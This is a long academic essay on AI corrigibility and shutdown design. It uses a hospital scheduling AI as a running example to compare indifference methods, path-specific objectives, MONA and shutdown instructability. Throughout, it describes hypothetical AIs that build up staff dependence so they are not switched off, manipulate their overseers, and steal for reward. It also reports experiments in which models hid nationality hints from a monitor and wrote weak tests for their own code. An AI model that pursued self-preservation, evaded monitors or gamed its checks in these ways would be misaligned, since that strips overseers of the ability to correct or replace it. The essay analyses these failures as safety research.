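The ordinary maximiser avoids most of the loss by making shutdown unlikely. Under utility indifference, the compensation cancels the loss. An agent following Thornley's rule can do neither, so it trains the staff. It does this because its designers made it value how the hospital fares without it. Neutrality about shutdown alone would not have led it to train them.

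### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad thinks that Thornley's first theorem shows less than it seems to about whether AI systems will resist people. He compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk than not, but would rather drop it if told to. The theorem describes only the kind of preference the dog has before the command. A person's request to shut down gives an AI evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An AI that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to interfere with the shutdown button after such a request, which conflicts with Thornley's third assumption.

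Thorstad argues that the theorem points to a serious danger only if we assume that AI systems will be badly confused about what people want or will care very little about it. Thornley's evidence that full alignment is difficult doesn't establish this, because a system can fall short of full alignment without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

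This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict open defiance. It is less reassuring about dependence, because an AI creates dependence before anyone asks it to stop, and the dependence may be why nobody ever asks. The preferences that matter at that stage are the ones the dog has before anyone speaks. Respect for people's wishes could still restrain the AI, but only if it works out what the administrators would want without being told.

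Thorstad also complains that designs like Thornley's sacrifice too much performance. He adapts an example from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026). The paper trains agents to vary the length of their trajectories at random by penalising them for repeatedly choosing the same length. In Thorstad's version, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. The game lasts two moves unless the agent lands on a particular square, which adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect both coins. An agent trained by the paper's method keeps choosing at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that not paying tax will leave him richer whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

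Thornley has an answer to the part about randomness. A competent agent in the real world never completely rules out any time of shutdown, so all its options involve the same possible lengths, and it has no reason to pick between them at random. But he accepts the kind of mistake the tax dodger makes. In one of his own examples, an agent can earn its owner \$1 honestly or steal \$2. Either way, it will make another \$100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The owner's expected gain is

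honest work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = \$100

theft: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = \$3

A neutral agent steals, since \$2 is better than \$1 and \$102 is better than \$101. Thornley replies that the owner can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, and can keep correcting such mistakes because the agent won't resist. This depends on shutdown doing the owner little harm. A hospital that would now be at −8 without its scheduler might tolerate a lot of bad behaviour before taking the system offline for retraining.

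### Aiming to keep people in control

Designers who follow Armstrong or Thornley want an AI that has no wish to undermine people's control. The AI researcher Max Harms argues that this isn't enough. He proposes training an AI whose only goal is to empower its principal (the person or people it answers to) to correct it freely. The principal should be able to fix flaws in how the AI is built, how it thinks and what it does, including the consequences of its past actions. "Freely" means that the AI isn't steering the principal's choices. On this view, the AI draws up rotas because the principal told it to, and following instructions is part of keeping the principal in charge.

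Harms points out that an indifferent AI won't mend a broken stop button or report problems. He also thinks an AI could become harder to stop without resisting. It might simplify its operations and happen to remove a means of control, or build factories that can withstand an attack because the most efficient designs are sturdy. Thornley replies that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources on hiding its bad behaviour, so people would notice and shut it down. Harms doubts that acting openly always takes fewer resources, since people who want to take over a company are often patient and subtle for reasons other than fear of being killed. At the hospital, openness might not help much, since the administrators could watch the clerks leave and still find, two years later, that they depend on the AI too much to switch it off.

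The difference matters most for dependence that an AI never sought. An indifferent AI has no more reason to repair the hospital's fallback than to damage it. If three clerks retire in the same month, an AI with Harms's goal has a reason to warn the administrators and offer to train replacements, even though it didn't cause the problem. It would also have a reason to share awkward cases with the clerks, even though this would reduce its output, because administrators who cannot manage without the AI are less free to correct it.

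Harms has tried to define power mathematically. He imagines a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her power over dinner is roughly how much more she values the dinners she gets, on average, than those she would get if someone with randomly chosen tastes gave the orders. If her servants bring what she orders only 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. But if they read her face and bring her favourite regardless of what she orders, her power is zero, even though she gets pizza every night.

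By this measure, an AI that gave the administrators everything they wanted, regardless of their instructions, would leave them powerless. The result also depends on which kind of power is measured. In year 3 the administrators have full power over whether the AI runs, because it stops when told to. They have much less power over how the hospital runs, because one of their options now leads to cancelled operations. To discourage dependence, the AI would have to care about their power over the hospital as well as their power to shut it down.

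Harms acknowledges that the AI in his proposal would usually prefer to stay on, because it can protect and serve its principal better while running. It therefore lacks the indifference to shutdown that Armstrong and Thornley were trying to achieve. Harms relies on the AI's aversion to manipulating people being stronger than its preference for staying on. If that aversion were flawed, the AI might conclude that the administrators had the most control while it was there to help them, and see no harm in making itself hard to remove.

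It is also unclear how much effort the AI should put into preserving people's ability to correct it. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A scheduler with Harms's goal might similarly hold so many practice shutdowns that it got little else done. The administrators could order it to stop, and it should obey. But if they also told it to retire the old software and let the clerks go, obeying would reduce the administrators' future freedom. Harms would have the AI warn them of consequences they hadn't foreseen, but if they went ahead anyway, they would still depend on it.

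To stop the AI from manipulating its principals, Harms's draft measure compares the values they are likely to have with a baseline, the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. One reader objected that such an AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others, since they would have been manipulated if it had done nothing. Harms noted that the measure would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy with its principals. He suggested a comparison over a much shorter period, with a world in which the AI happens to freeze for a minute.

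The same choice arises in measuring dependence. If the baseline is a hospital that never bought the AI, the scheduler has caused 8 points of damage by year 3, but it would also get the blame for clerks who would have retired anyway. If the baseline is a scheduler that freezes for a minute, the damage is hard to see. Spread over 8,000 awkward cases, it comes to a thousandth of a point per case, and an AI that disregards tiny effects would disregard every one of them. The short baseline also moves. By year 3 it starts from −8, so an AI that leaves the hospital there has made nothing worse. (Carey and Everitt's outcome-based definition, shutdown instructability, has to set a reference level too.)

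Thornley doubts that training would reliably produce an AI with Harms's goal, because "empower" and "manipulate" are complicated ideas that an AI could learn wrongly. Harms would start with uncontroversial examples in familiar settings and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. A critic worried that the examples would mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, and that the AI would learn one of them by chance. Thornley suggested combining the two approaches by training an agent to be neutral about when it stops and then, among histories of the same length, to prefer those in which people have more control. If the second part failed, the AI would still not give anything up to prolong its own operation, but it would make people depend on it whenever its work had that side effect.

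## Training an AI to have no motive to create dependence

Armstrong's and Thornley's designs change how an AI values being switched off. Designers could instead intervene earlier, by training the AI so that it gains nothing from its effects on the people around it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. An AI trained this way may still change people and doesn't try to avoid it, but it gets no credit for reward it obtains through the change.

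The method is for "delicate state", a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. Subtle means that designers can't easily specify what condition it should be in, and manipulable means that an agent acting on it deliberately can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a designer who rewarded an AI for giving people the right beliefs would first have to decide what those were. The hospital clerks' skills seem delicate too. The self-preserving scheduler easily erodes them on purpose, and designers can't say in general which skills a hospital should keep, because some are worth losing.

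### Rewarding only the effects that bypass the delicate part

The method has five steps:

1. The designers draw a causal diagram of the agent's decision, its reward and everything in between, and mark the delicate part.
2. They choose a default action, something they would trust the agent to do.
3. They work out how the delicate part would evolve if the agent took the default action.
4. For each action the agent might take, they calculate the reward with the delicate part held to that default course, while everything else responds to the action as usual.
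5. They train the agent to choose the action with the highest reward calculated in this way.

The agent's actions can't change the default course, so it can't raise its score through the delicate part. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive over that part.

Version B of the hospital AI, which cares about two years of output, preferred doing all the work itself (D) to training the staff (T) by 190 to 150, because dependent staff raised its chance of renewal from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose the designers mark the staff's skill as delicate and make T the default. The AI then values D using the chance of renewal it would have with trained staff, so D is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, the same as T. This removes the motive to create dependence. But if training also reduces output, the AI still has an ordinary reason to choose D, and the staff lose their skills anyway.

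For this reason the method needs a third property, stability. A delicate part of the world is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it rarely damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They also compare it to a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Removing the motive makes an AI safe only where accidental damage would be small.

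The default action also matters. To set it, designers can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part at its present value. Everitt and colleagues' recommender uses the last method, earning its reward from a fixed model of the user's original preferences. Suppose the hospital AI can write explanations of its rotas at a cost of 3 units a year, and only clerks who are in practice would use them to catch mistakes, worth 8 units. The explanations are worth a net 5 units if the default is to share cases with the clerks, but they lose 3 if the default is for the AI to do everything, so it stops writing them. A designer who took the hospital's current way of working as the default could build dependence into the baseline.

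An AI that plans as if human skill followed an imaginary course can also misjudge the consequences of its own work. For example, in January it might be able to commit the hospital to an upgrade worth 5 units that will take the AI offline for a weekend in December. The hospital would lose 1 unit that weekend if the clerks covering it were in practice, but 20 if they had handled no cases all year. If the AI keeps every case for itself but predicts the clerks' skill from a default of sharing cases, it will expect a net gain of 4 units and cause a net loss of 15.

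### The barging task and the simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and collects the 10.

The path-specific agent's designers marked the person's position as delicate and treated it as fixed at "on the path". Under that assumption, the agent gains nothing from the short route even after barging, so it took the long route and earned a reward of 1. The designers intended this low score because the reward never included the harm to the person.

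The agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. In another version, it took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short route, since he was no longer in the way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected measure that subtracts 11 for each push, it scored 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. An AI trained like this would also make use of a hospital's dependence once it existed, and would have no motive to undo it.

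The second simulation used a model of content recommendation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user and earned a reward for each click. Users who clicked became more active on the platform, and users became more interested in whatever the networks showed them. Every ten steps the most successful networks replaced the least successful, which favoured networks that made their users more predictable.

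Farquhar and colleagues marked the users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that decided which networks survived. Over 100 runs from different random starting points, all three ways of setting the default reduced the drift in preferences, with similar accuracy. The version that simulated a default policy did slightly better than the others. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because in this model people come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations increased the drift because they showed a user the same topic more often.

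An older remedy, context swapping, moves the networks between groups of users so that they are less likely to benefit from changes they have caused. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had found that it worked in simple tests but not in content recommendation. In the 2022 experiment, it slowed preference drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

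The designers assumed that it was wrong for a recommender to try to change what users prefer, but fine for it to build loyalty by serving them well, so they didn't mark loyalty as delicate. Loyalty changed about as much as before. In the hospital, the equivalent distinction is between lost benefit and a worsened fallback. If designers mark the clerks' skill as delicate but not the administrators' satisfaction, the AI can still try to win renewal by producing good rotas. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to mark is a complicated ethical choice.

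### Marking the shutdown instruction

Designers could mark the instruction to shut down instead of anyone's skill. The idea developed from Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. Taylor's example is an AI that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the program that computes the signal, and so has no reason to rewrite that program. When the ignored channel is the shutdown instruction, the method is called causal indifference. The AI maximises

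expected normal reward if told to carry on + expected shutdown reward if told to stop

and treats each instruction as arriving whatever it has done beforehand. Designers can weight the two terms differently.

Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI prepares for shutdown, unlike an AI with utility indifference. In the earlier case, training cuts output to 90 a year, and the AI loses 40 units if the staff can't cope with a shutdown after one year. With equal weights, D scores 200 + 60 = 260 and T scores 180 + 90 = 270, so the AI trains the staff, as an agent following Thornley's rule would.

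But a hospital can stop using an AI without pressing its shutdown button. In *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor imagines people who press the button, find that it doesn't work, and turn to bombs. The AI plans as if the shutdown instruction never reaches it, even if people try to send it, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating them. A hospital would more likely let its contract lapse. Suppose the chance of this is 20% if the staff are trained and 2% if they are dependent, and training doesn't reduce output. Even if nobody gives the shutdown instruction, D is worth 100 + 0.98 × 100 = 198 and T is worth 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 180, so the AI again has a motive to create dependence.

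Marking skill has the opposite weakness, because it deals with every way of ending the AI's service but only one source of dependence. Version B would still gain by storing the rota data in a format that nothing else can read.

| Marked as delicate | Motive removed | Motive that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The clerks' skill | To deskill the clerks in order to stay on | To lock up the hospital's data |
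| The shutdown instruction | To discourage that instruction | To discourage the hospital from ending the contract |
| Whether the AI stays in service | To stay on by any route | To use dependence for something else, such as a larger budget |

Marking continued service is the most thorough of these options, but it also removes the AI's incentive to earn renewal through good work.

Causal indifference has other faults. The AI calculates as if the button had no connection to people's wish to press it, so Taylor expects it to accept bets that make sense only if that were true. A commenter on Taylor's earlier post wanted an AI that would treat signs of an approaching shutdown as a hint that its goal was wrong and begin winding down safely. The proposed designs disregard such signs, so an AI that saw the administrators growing worried would not respond by preparing the clerks.

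Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can keep people in control, but they assume that the resulting AI already meets their condition of caution, which rules out making itself indispensable, and that people will ask for shutdown whenever they ought to. In their counterexample, a causally indifferent AI manipulates a person because doing so benefits it for reasons unrelated to the shutdown instruction. As a result, he sometimes fails to request a shutdown he would have wanted, and on average he ends up worse off than if the AI had shut down.

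### When skill and workload change together

Even when designers mark the right variable, an AI may learn to reach the same result through a different variable. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe a mobile game that matches each new player with a stronger opponent. If the opponent wins with an expensive mace, the new player may wrongly conclude that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buy it. To remove the motive for this trick, designers could have the AI predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons had never changed.

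But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. The new ranking and the new knowledge always appear together in the AI's data, so the AI can't tell which of them leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

At the hospital, the clerks' skill and workload could be tied together in the same way. When the AI takes their cases, they have less to do and get out of practice, and the administrators become more likely to renew. Suppose the AI attributes the renewals to the lighter workload, which the designers left unmarked. Even with skill held to its default course, the AI still expects D to bring a 0.9 chance of renewal, so it prefers D to T by 190 to 150, as before.

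A researcher who helped develop the theory of control incentives replied that removing an incentive had never ruled out side effects. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than that, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the marked variable. This seems right for the hospital AI, which would pursue a light workload to get renewed, and the clerks would lose their skill as a result.

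Another commenter suggested marking the player's knowledge too, but warned that every addition makes the AI less able to pursue its goal in the real world. For example, a hospital AI that ignored its effect on workloads would schedule poorly. It might help to collect data from hospitals that give their clerks regular practice while the AI handles most cases. The designers could then see whether light workloads still led to renewal when skills stayed high.

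Such data would not fully solve the measurement problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that, over more than one time step, experiments alone can't in general identify the effects that their method rewards. Nobody can observe a hospital in which the AI did all the work while the clerks' skill changed as if they had done some of it. Designers can simulate such a case, but they would need a good model of how clerks learn and forget.

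### Would people's skills survive an AI with no motive?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. A clerk's skill is less protected, because she keeps it by practising, and a scheduler that does her work takes that practice away whether or not it has any motive to affect her skill. A better scheduler may do this faster, since the hospital will trust it with more cases, just as the more accurate recommenders changed their users' preferences more.

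Even preferences may be less stable than the argument about political beliefs suggests. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in psychology and economics and conclude that people form their preferences partly through the choices they make and the tools they use. They think no design that structures people's interactions is neutral, so they want developers to govern how AI changes people's preferences over time. If they are right, every default action has some influence, and designers have to decide which influences are acceptable.

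Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple mathematical model of growing reliance. It describes an AI that only gives advice, and measures reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round,

new reliance = (1 − *d*) × old reliance + *g* × (1 − old reliance)

where *d* is the rate at which reliance fades and *g* is how strongly the latest message builds it. If both rates stay constant, reliance settles at *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*). Suppose reliance fades at 0.02 a week, ordinary helpful advice builds it at 0.05, and advice designed to create reliance builds it at 0.2. It would settle at 91% with the manipulative adviser and at 71% with the merely helpful one. On these invented figures, removing the motive makes a real difference but leaves most of the reliance in place.

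Oberman illustrates this with a driver who at first checks an app's directions but gradually stops because they are usually right. A year later he can't work out the route alone, though his goals haven't changed. The model leaves out the loss of unassisted skill, which Oberman lists as a limitation, so it probably understates how hard it would be for the driver to go back to navigating alone. In the model, a message can also build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking whether each piece of advice changed his behaviour would miss this effect.

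So skill at work that an AI has taken over is unlikely to be stable by default. But Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree, and a hospital can increase it. If the clerks drew up the rotas by hand one day a week, their skills would be much less likely to fade by accident. An AI that benefited from their dependence might still undermine this practice, for instance by scheduling it on the easiest day of the week. An AI without that motive would have no reason to do so except to gain output. Marking skill as delicate therefore helps most where the hospital already takes steps to maintain it.

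### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related way of removing motives, called *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They trained an AI to maximise only the reward for its current step, but included in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. They proved that the AI then has no incentive to control anything in later steps.

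A slightly longer planning horizon can give an AI a motive to create dependence. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for approval never includes cultivating reliance when sessions last fifteen rounds, but does when they last sixteen. Clearing what carries over between sessions also removes the incentive if it is done often enough, but it doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

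In one MONA experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that using nationality would improve the model's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor failed to catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality. MONA also prevented a model from writing weak tests for its own code, and stopped an agent in a grid world from blocking a camera to score twice.

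At the hospital, MONA would turn version B into something like version A, whose objective is only this year's output. If training took time, that change alone would still leave the AI choosing D, which scores 100, over T, which scores 90. But an overseer who saw that the clerks would get out of practice could add 15 units to the reward for training them, raising T to 105. The AI would then have an incentive to keep the clerks in practice, which marking their skill as delicate wouldn't provide. However, this works only if the overseer foresees the problem, and the AI still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

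The overseer also has to base its judgement on a forecast rather than on results. In a further loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The summaries again contained hints about nationality. The researchers describe this set-up as conceptually related to decoupled approval, which the 2022 paper had listed as a special case of path-specific objectives. The hospital could make the same mistake by basing its approval on the output that followed each decision, including output from renewal. D would then beat T by 190 to 135, as it did under the AI's original objective, and the motive to create dependence would return.

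Good approval is hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world with the camera. In the original data, an ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with ideal approval never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it, the best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might help. Longer training might also bring the cheating back, since an agent that rarely completes its task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

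None of these experiments measured whether people became dependent on an AI. MONA removes the reward for multi-step plans, but not for a single harmful step that brings an immediate benefit. Clerks lose their skills over many months, but an AI could create dependence in one step by deleting the old scheduling software to free up storage it wanted that day.

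## Definitions of corrigibility that look only at outcomes

An AI that deletes a hospital's old scheduling software to free up storage leaves the hospital as exposed as one that deletes it to avoid being replaced. Carey and Everitt define a kind of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, that treats these two AIs alike because it depends on what an AI does and what results, not on its reasons.

Their running example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The chatbot makes two decisions. It first chooses how to steer the conversation, which may affect whether the user tells it to stop. After the user answers, it chooses whether to stop or carry on, for example by opening a new window. For a hospital scheduler, the first decision covers its three years of drawing up rotas, and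 the second is how it responds to the administrators' order.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the formulas below, H is the person's instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. S = 0 means that the AI has shut down, along with any other agents it has created. U is how good the result is for the person, and U_off is how good it would be if the AI shut down after everything it had done so far. E stands for an expected value. A shutdown instructable AI meets three conditions:

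1. Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks for shutdown, the AI is certain to shut down. The "do" extends this to requests that the person would never make in practice.
2. Vigilance: if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U_off | what the person knows], then H = 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever their information implies that leaving the AI on would be worse. The AI has to make sure that this is always true of them.
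3. Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down would leave the person at or above a neutral level.

A vigilant person may also ask for shutdown when it isn't needed. But acting on their own opinion of the AI isn't enough to make them vigilant, because the expected values depend on how the AI will actually behave.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. If running the AI would be worse than stopping it, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI stops, so the AI runs only when running is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped, which caution guarantees would be no worse than neutral.

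Obedience and vigilance alone can't guarantee that the hospital ends up no worse off than before it bought the scheduler. Suppose that in year 3 the scheduler begins double-booking operating theatres, so the hospital is at −5 with it on. Switching it off would take the hospital to −8, which is worse, so a vigilant administrator need not ask for shutdown. The AI has disobeyed no order and told no lies, yet the hospital is below its starting point of 0. Caution rules this case out because shutdown would also leave the hospital below 0. Carey and Everitt's weaker version of the definition requires the AI to obey only the requests it actually receives. Without caution, an AI that had made itself indispensable could meet that version because nobody ever asked it to shut down.

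Foreseeing the dependence doesn't let the administrators prevent it either. Suppose they expect a 30% chance that they will later put the probability of the earlier hidden fault, a loss of 100, at 30%, and a 70% chance that they will put it at 5%. On the earlier figures, letting the scheduler continue into its year 3 condition is worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.5. Keeping the year 1 arrangement would be worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, but an off switch only lets them choose between letting the AI continue and switching it off, which is worth 0, so they let it continue.

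### Why they left intent out

Carey and Everitt accept that definitions based on intent have some intuitive appeal. They also note that directly formalising the 2015 ban on attempted manipulation would probably require a formal account of intent. They prefer a behavioural definition because it is easier to test, since it doesn't require access to the AI's internals or the assumption that the AI maximises a utility function.

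Carey gave a further reason in a comment under Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023). People need to be able to give the right instruction, and an AI may leave them unable to even if it never intentionally manipulates them. If nobody asked, the time-saving scheduler might never mention that the clerks were losing their skills. The administrators would then lack information they needed, although nobody had tried to mislead them. Carey thinks that anyone who wants to rely on a ban on manipulation must first show that the ban would keep overseers vigilant.

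The advantage in testing is limited. Administrators can test obedience by ordering a shutdown, though successful trials can't prove that the AI would obey in every situation. They can estimate U_off by running the hospital without the AI for a while. In year 1 they would lose only the AI's benefit, but in year 3 the test itself would cause cancelled operations, so caution is easiest to test before there is any sign that it has failed.

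A behavioural definition also can't be used to certify an AI in isolation, because shutdown instructability depends on both the AI and the particular person it works with. The thwarted scheduler, whose clerks kept up their skills despite it, is cautious in their hospital but would be incautious in one with less determined clerks.

A definition that leaves out intent can still use causal analysis. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, supplements the instrumental control incentive with a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether the influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. Version A of the hospital AI left the staff untrained only to save time, so it has no incentive to control their dependence, but the impact incentive is designed to capture this kind of influence.

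### How caution judges the schedulers

In the table, the pre-AI level of 0 is neutral, and each AI is assumed to obey and to have vigilant overseers. The generous scheduler, a new case, wants to be kept on and pursues this only by doing outstanding work, so the hospital is at +30 with it on and would return to 0 without it.

| Scheduler | AI on | AI off | Wants to stay on? | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
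| Time-saving, year 3 | +12 | −8 | No | No |
| Self-preserving, year 3 | +12 | −8 | Yes | No |
| Either of these after it turns harmful | −5 | −8 | Either | No |
| Careful, sharing a quarter of the awkward cases | +11 | −1 | No | No |
| Thwarted | +12 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Generous | +30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The verdict under caution is the same for the time-saving and self-preserving schedulers because it depends only on how a shutdown would affect the hospital. That seems right if the purpose is to keep correction possible, since the administrators have no tolerable alternative even if the dependence has an innocent explanation.

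The careful scheduler's failure is harder to accept, since the scheduler gave up some performance to protect the hospital. It fails because −1 is below 0, and the condition treats −1 the same as −80. The scheduler would pass if it shared slightly more of the awkward cases. A designer who only wanted a pass would have no reason to reduce the damage from −80 to −1, even though that would make a great difference to the administrators.

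The generous scheduler passes even though its shutdown cost is 30, higher than the year 3 cost of 20. Its administrators would switch it off only if they thought the hidden fault was more than 30% likely. But a high shutdown cost does them less harm when the fallback is intact. If they think the fault is 25% likely, they leave the AI on and expect 30 − 25 = 5. Administrators with the same suspicion in year 3 switch off their scheduler and end up with −8.

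The case for passing the generous scheduler assumes that its overseers judge it accurately. Suppose they think the fault is 25% likely, but their evidence supports 60%. Leaving the AI on is actually worth 30 − 60 = −30. The same mistake would have done no harm with the year 1 scheduler, because the overseers would have switched it off even at 25%. Their mistake is formally a failure of vigilance, so a generous AI must make sure that gratitude doesn't bias its overseers' judgement. The definition also covers only the value to one person or group. If the fault would mainly hurt patients elsewhere, administrators who didn't count that harm could leave the AI on and still be vigilant by their own values.

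An AI's motive may still matter for what it does next. In the formal definition, caution applies to everything the AI's policy would lead it to do before a shutdown, so an AI that does excellent work at first and later turns to lock-in would fail at that later stage. But overseers in year 1 can see only what the AI has done so far, so a wish to stay on is still a useful warning.

The definition permits some manipulation too. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm from the manipulation, a vigilant person would not have to ask for shutdown. The generous scheduler could talk the administrators into a larger budget than it needed, as long as the hospital was still better off with the scheduler than without it.

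### Non-obstruction

A person could be doing well under an AI without being in control of it. The researcher Alex Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because they want an AI that won't get in their way, whatever they turn out to value. He called this non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt formalise it by imagining that the person's values change, along with the instructions they give as a result. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them,

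E[U] ≥ E[U_off]

so that the person always does at least as well as if the AI had shut down. Ties count, which means that an AI that always shuts down is non-obstructive.

Two versions of the chatbot show what this adds. The first lets users make up their own minds and obeys them. The second manipulates users into saying the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they say. Both stop for exactly the users who would be better off stopping. If half the users value the conversation at +1 and half at −1, both chatbots produce an average value of 0.5. But the manipulative chatbot gives users what they want only because it has guessed their values correctly. If they come to care only about being obeyed, it leaves them at −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

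Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values that leaves them vigilant. An obedient AI that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive because, whatever the person comes to value, they ask for shutdown whenever it would be better, and the AI complies. Conversely, if the AI would disobey or the person would fail to ask in some situation, there are values under which that single lapse is so bad that shutting down would have been better. The result covers only changes that preserve vigilance because someone with new values might also stop paying attention.

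The theorem doesn't involve caution, so a non-obstructive AI can still be indispensable. The scheduler that double-books operating theatres leaves the hospital at −5, which is better than the −8 it would get by shutting the scheduler down. If the administrators' priorities changed so that leaving it on was worth −20 to them, they would switch it off and get the same −8. The scheduler doesn't interfere with their choice between the two options, although it has already made shutdown a bad one.

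The verdict depends on when the comparison starts. Turner originally compared turning an AI on with never turning it on. By that standard the scheduler does obstruct the administrators, who would be at 0 if they had never bought it. It also obstructs them if they simply decide to go back to drawing up rotas by hand, which they could easily do before it arrived. Carey and Everitt compare leaving the AI on with shutting it down after it has acted. Overseers face this choice in practice, but the shutdown outcome then already includes any damage to the fallback.

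### Choosing the neutral level

Caution restores a fixed point of comparison, and someone has to choose it. Carey and Everitt write the neutral level as 0 and note that people can shift any utility scale so that 0 stands for whatever level they require. This makes no difference to the mathematics, but it can decide whether a particular AI passes. Here are some candidates for the hospital, which would be at −8 without its scheduler in year 3:

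| Neutral level | On the hospital's scale | Is −8 acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| How the hospital ran before the AI | 0 | No, by 8 points |
| How it would run now if it had never bought the AI, and some clerks had retired anyway | −3 | No, by 5 points |
| How it would run now if it had spent the money on better ordinary software | +4 | No, by 12 points |
| The worst level at which it can still treat emergencies safely | −10 | Yes |

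The pre-AI level is easy to measure, but using it as the baseline counts unrelated retirements against the AI. A baseline of what would have happened without the AI corrects for this, but nobody can observe it. It can also make the standard stricter. If the hospital would otherwise have bought better software and reached +4, an AI that left the hospital's fallback at 0 would fail without having damaged anything. A safety floor is the most practical of these standards but also the weakest, because it would let the scheduler use up all the hospital's spare capacity above −10.

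It is also unclear what period the outcome should cover. Suppose the scheduler brought gains of 10, 11 and 12 points in its first three years, and that after a shutdown the hospital would spend four years at −8 before it recovered. If U counts the whole period, shutting down leaves the hospital at 33 − 32 = +1, so the AI counts as cautious. If U counts only what happens from the shutdown on, the total is −32 and the AI fails. Under the whole-period count, an AI could pass even if shutting it down would leave people badly off, as long as it had helped them enough beforehand. The forward-looking count makes more sense for keeping correction possible, because past benefits don't reduce the losses administrators would face if they switched off the AI.

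An expected level can also pass when one possible outcome is very bad. If the hospital would have a 90% chance of managing at +1 after a shutdown and a 10% chance of collapsing to −8, its expected level is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, which passes. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so a hospital averse to that risk would have to score the collapse below −8.

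### Unknown values and systems that can't simply stop

Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of how good an outcome really is for people. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises an AI's task score subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and it produces a shutdown instructable AI whenever one is possible. But they acknowledge that to apply it directly, designers would need people's true utility function, and that if they had it, they could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for a way to correct the AI. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly complains that work of this kind assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline and is therefore hard to use in practice.

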